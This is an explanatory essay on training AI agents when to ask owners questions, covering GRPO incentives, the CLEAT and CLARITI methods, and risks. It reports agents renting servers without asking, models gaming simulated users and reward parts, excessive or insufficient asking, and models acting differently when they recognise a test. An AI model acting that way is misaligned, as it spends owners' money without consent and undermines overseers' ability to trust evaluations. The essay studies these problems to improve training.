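Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes its better attempts more likely. One common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with each other:

advantage = (score of this attempt − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

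Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in attempts with a positive advantage. Suppose the task is the slow checkout page, and an attempt scores 1 if the page becomes fast and 0 if it doesn't. In six of eight attempts, the agent rents a server without asking and succeeds. In the seventh, it asks first, gets an answer and succeeds. In the eighth, it asks and runs out of time. The average score is 0.875. Before the division, each attempt without a question has an advantage of +0.125, while the two with questions average −0.375. So the model learns to rent without asking, even if half the owners would have objected to the bill.

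If all eight attempts had succeeded, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing about asking questions. Including the owner's priorities in the score would help, but a lucky guess would still score as well as an informed choice, or better if the score penalized questions.

Experiments offer suggestive evidence for this. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) describes current agents as largely optimized for working alone. It reports that on software tasks with missing information, giving a separate agent the job of spotting gaps raised the share of tasks solved from 61.2% to 69.4%. In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with ordinary GRPO, then tested whether it asked about vague instructions and went ahead with clear ones. It judged correctly 66.05% of the time, compared with 65.74% before training, although the same training improved its travel planning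 from 26.7% to 42.3%. So rewarding results made the model better at the task but barely improved its judgment about when to ask. This doesn't prove that completion rewards made it guess more, and the reward also gave credit for meeting the user's requirements.

### CLEAT: measuring what a question adds

CLEAT changes the comparison. Instead of crediting a question because the attempt succeeded, it measures how much better the agent did than it would have done without asking:

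value of a question = average score after asking − average score after going ahead

Huang, Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that land at different times. Asking when the user has to arrive helps the agent choose, while asking which airline the user prefers reveals a preference that doesn't affect the choice.

CLEAT's measure is close to the value of information, but the standard theory assumes someone who makes the best use of every answer, while CLEAT measures how much an answer helps the agent given how the agent actually uses it. In one travel task, a user wanted "the same airline logo on every plane". The untrained model copied this into a search that didn't work, so the answer helped it little. The trained model chose an itinerary with a single airline.

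The training works as follows:

1. The system stops at a point in a conversation where the agent could ask something. A fixed component lists up to six pieces of missing information.
2. From this point, with the same hidden user goal, the agent finishes the task five times. In two runs it simply goes ahead, though it may still ask questions of its own. In two it first gets an answer about the most promising item on the list, and in one it gets an answer about another item.
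3. The difference between the average scores becomes the measured value of each question.
4. A small add-on model, the controller, learns to predict these values. The agent itself learns from the scores of the individual runs, each compared with the runs where it went ahead.
5. The process starts again with the updated agent, because a question may become more useful as the agent learns to use answers, or unnecessary as it learns to manage alone.

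After training, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. Otherwise, the agent continues without asking.

On the test of vague and clear instructions, CLEAT's judgment accuracy rose to 83.95%, compared with 77.47% for the best competing method, which trained the model to imitate good examples. CLEAT asked about 85.6% of the vague requests and went ahead with the rest. It did best in all ten test settings, including two kinds of task it had not trained on. On travel planning it scored 63.7%, and the trained agent scored 59.5% without the controller, so most of the improvement was in the agent itself. When the team stopped updating the controller during training, results fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

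The agent asked at the right time, but on a set of questions with missing information, it cleared up every missing point in only 34.9% of cases. An operations agent would have the same weakness if it asked about the budget but not the backups.

The main obstacle to using CLEAT in operations is that it treats questions as free unless the benchmark sets a price. In the ten cases above, a controller that treated questions as free would ask every time and cost the owner $600. If the $60 cost of each question were included, a checkout question would be worth −$44 and a commitment question $10,440, so the controller would ask only about the two commitments. The formula already has a term for this cost, so the change is easy.

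Its measurements are also noisy. If the agent succeeds half the time whether or not it asks, a comparison of two runs with two others has a standard error of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single comparison is almost uninformative, so the controller has to learn from many. All the users were simulated, the model had only 4 billion parameters, and none of the tasks involved infrastructure.

### CLARITI: a reward for good questions

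Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) took a cheaper route with CLARITI, a small model that writes questions for a separate coding agent. They considered rewarding it for the coding agent's success, but every set of questions would then have needed a complete run of that agent. They rewarded the questions themselves instead, after measuring what makes a question useful. (Vijayvargiya also led the *Ambig-SWE* study of vague software reports.)

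The researchers first removed different kinds of information from software problem reports and counted how often the agent still found a fix. Its success rate fell from 43.8% with the full reports to 23.7% with the reduced ones. They then estimated how much each kind of information contributed. Error information, such as the message a program prints when it crashes, scored highest (0.183), followed by details of how to make the repair (0.098) and a description of the correct behaviour (0.057). The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this order is only a trend.

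Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig also argue that people often leave out things that matter less. That claim is shaky because the paper's figures conflict. Error information is missing from 65% of the vaguest reports according to its table, but from 33% according to its text. If the table is right, people most often omit the information that matters most.

The reward has four equal parts:

reward = ¼ × (new + specific + answerable + important)

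Each part prevents a different way of gaming the others. A model could easily ask answerable questions by asking for information already in the report, so the first part penalises those. It could also learn a few stock questions, such as which version the user has, and send them to everyone, so the second part penalises questions that resemble each other or those about other reports. The third checks that the full report contains the answer, which rules out asking a user about the "internal execution order" of a component. The fourth gives more credit for asking about the kinds of information that had mattered most. A set of questions that scores too low on one part gets no credit for the later ones.

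| Source of questions | Problems solved | Questions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full report, no questions needed | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI used a model of only 8 billion parameters and matched GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions. That saving is the main result. Its lead of 1.2 points is only three problems out of 250, so I would call it a draw. Without the third part of the reward, success fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking no questions, apparently because bad questions had filled the agent's instructions with useless material.

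By the study's measure, only about 37% of CLARITI's questions were answerable, almost the same share as GPT-5's. The user in the study was a language model that had the full report, and CLARITI could ask it questions only once, before work began.

An operations team couldn't reuse CLARITI's list of what matters, because an agent can usually read error messages in the logs and has little reason to ask for them. Researchers could still apply the method by removing the budget from some tasks, the latency target from others and the limit on data loss from the rest, and measuring how much regret each omission causes. The third part of the reward would be especially useful for steering the model towards questions that owners can answer, such as a choice between two priced options.

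### Written principles with reasons

Developers can also train a model on written principles that include the reasons behind them. Anthropic's constitution, for example, explains why Claude should be especially careful before destructive actions.

Teaching an agent the reason for a rule can help it handle cases that look different from its training examples. Suppose training rewards an agent for asking before it signs one-year commitments. The agent may learn to ask only when a command contains the word "purchase", and could then release a public network address without asking. Releasing the address costs nothing but may be impossible to reverse, because another customer might get it. An agent that had learned to ask before irreversible steps, because the owner may have plans it can't see, would have reason to ask in both cases.

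Principles are much less helpful with quantities. A principle about respecting the owner's time doesn't settle whether an answer worth $16 justifies an interruption that costs $60. A model may also know a principle and fail to follow it. In the *TellOnce* study, models given all of a user's rules still satisfied only 55% of the relevant preferences, and in HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes acknowledged that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Having the rules or recognizing a problem during a task isn't the same as being trained on principles, but these results suggest that understanding alone won't be enough.

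The two methods should work well together, since the agent can learn what to consider from principles and how much weight to give each consideration from measured regret. Neither CLEAT nor CLARITI compared the two. A fair comparison would train two copies of a model on the same decisions, one with scores and one with explained principles, and then test both on a type of decision that was not in the training data, such as how long to keep logs.

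### How the training could go wrong

An agent may learn to ask questions to avoid blame. If training penalizes wrong actions but not questions, asking is always the safe choice, and the owner ends up making every decision. LHAW's results suggest some excessive asking. GPT-5.2 asked the user at least one question in 97% of runs on one of the paper's three sources of tasks. Across all three, a language model acting as judge found needless questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs that included questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 80 more questions when the prompt described a user waiting to answer and told it not to guess, but its progress on the tasks improved by only 2.3 points. These results don't show why models ask, but a penalty for each question should reduce needless asking whatever the cause, as should training on cases where the files already contain the answer.

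A model can also learn to exploit simulated users. After the first stage of CLARITI's training, the model often asked for details that the report already contained and relied on stock questions, so the reward penalises both. An agent trained with a simulated owner might learn that "which option would you choose?" always gets the right answer, when a real owner would first want to know the prices. CLARITI's developers used one model as judge during training and another for the final evaluation, which makes it harder for tricks learned in training to raise the final score. In CLEAT, the same model played the user and did the judging. Neither study included real users, so nobody knows how much of the improvement depends on the simulation.

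A third danger is that an agent learns one company's priorities as if they were everyone's. If 80% of owners at the training companies wanted one-year commitments, signing without asking would gain $4,000 on average, so the agent would learn to sign. At a company where only 30% of such commitments are welcome, it would then lose $23,500 on average. CLEAT did well on new kinds of task, but that result shows that its skill at asking carried over and doesn't measure this risk. The study of coding assistants by Xu and colleagues gives some indirect reason for concern, since GPT-5.5 gained almost as much from other users' histories as from the right user's. To reduce the risk, developers can vary the owners' weights widely during training and reserve some companies for the final test.

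Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Fu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished tests from real use with a score of 0.83, meaning that, given one example of each, it would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. The score measures only recognition, and an agent that recognises a test may still act the same way. A hidden-priorities test would be easy to recognise if every scenario had one slow page, two neat options and an owner who answers at once. Fu and colleagues removed formatting and phrases typical of AI writing from their instructions to make their tests harder to recognise. A company can go further by replaying its own past incidents and checking whether the agent asks as often in real work as it did in the test.

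### Training on cost and latency

Neither CLEAT nor CLARITI trained a model on tradeoffs between cloud costs and latency. The closest task in either study is CLEAT's travel planning, where the agent looks for the cheapest trip that fits preferences the user hasn't fully stated. The agent has to find out what the user cares about before it spends money, but its choice of trip doesn't put data such as order records at risk.

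The existing tools suggest that such training is feasible. CLEAT's full schedule is about 10,000 runs. If each run took the full hour that Incident-Arena allows, on one machine rented at $0.40 an hour, the servers would cost about $4,000. The model would cost more. An attempt at an Incident-Arena task uses 4 million tokens on average, so 10,000 attempts would use 40 billion, though many runs would start partway through a task and need fewer.

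The harder part is technical, because CLEAT needs to try both asking and going ahead from the same moment, and a live cluster changes all the time. Developers would have to save the system's entire state, including its databases and waiting requests, or rebuild the system and repeat every command up to that point. Even then, random differences in traffic could make one run look better than the other, so they would need to send the same recorded traffic to both.

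Training scenarios would also need owners with realistic preferences. A company could collect these preferences by showing the people responsible for its budgets and data a few dozen of its past decisions, with the prices and risks, and asking what they would have wanted. Their answers will disagree, and some people will change their minds when they see the bill. An agent would learn more from a training set that keeps those disagreements than from one that averages them into a single sensible owner.
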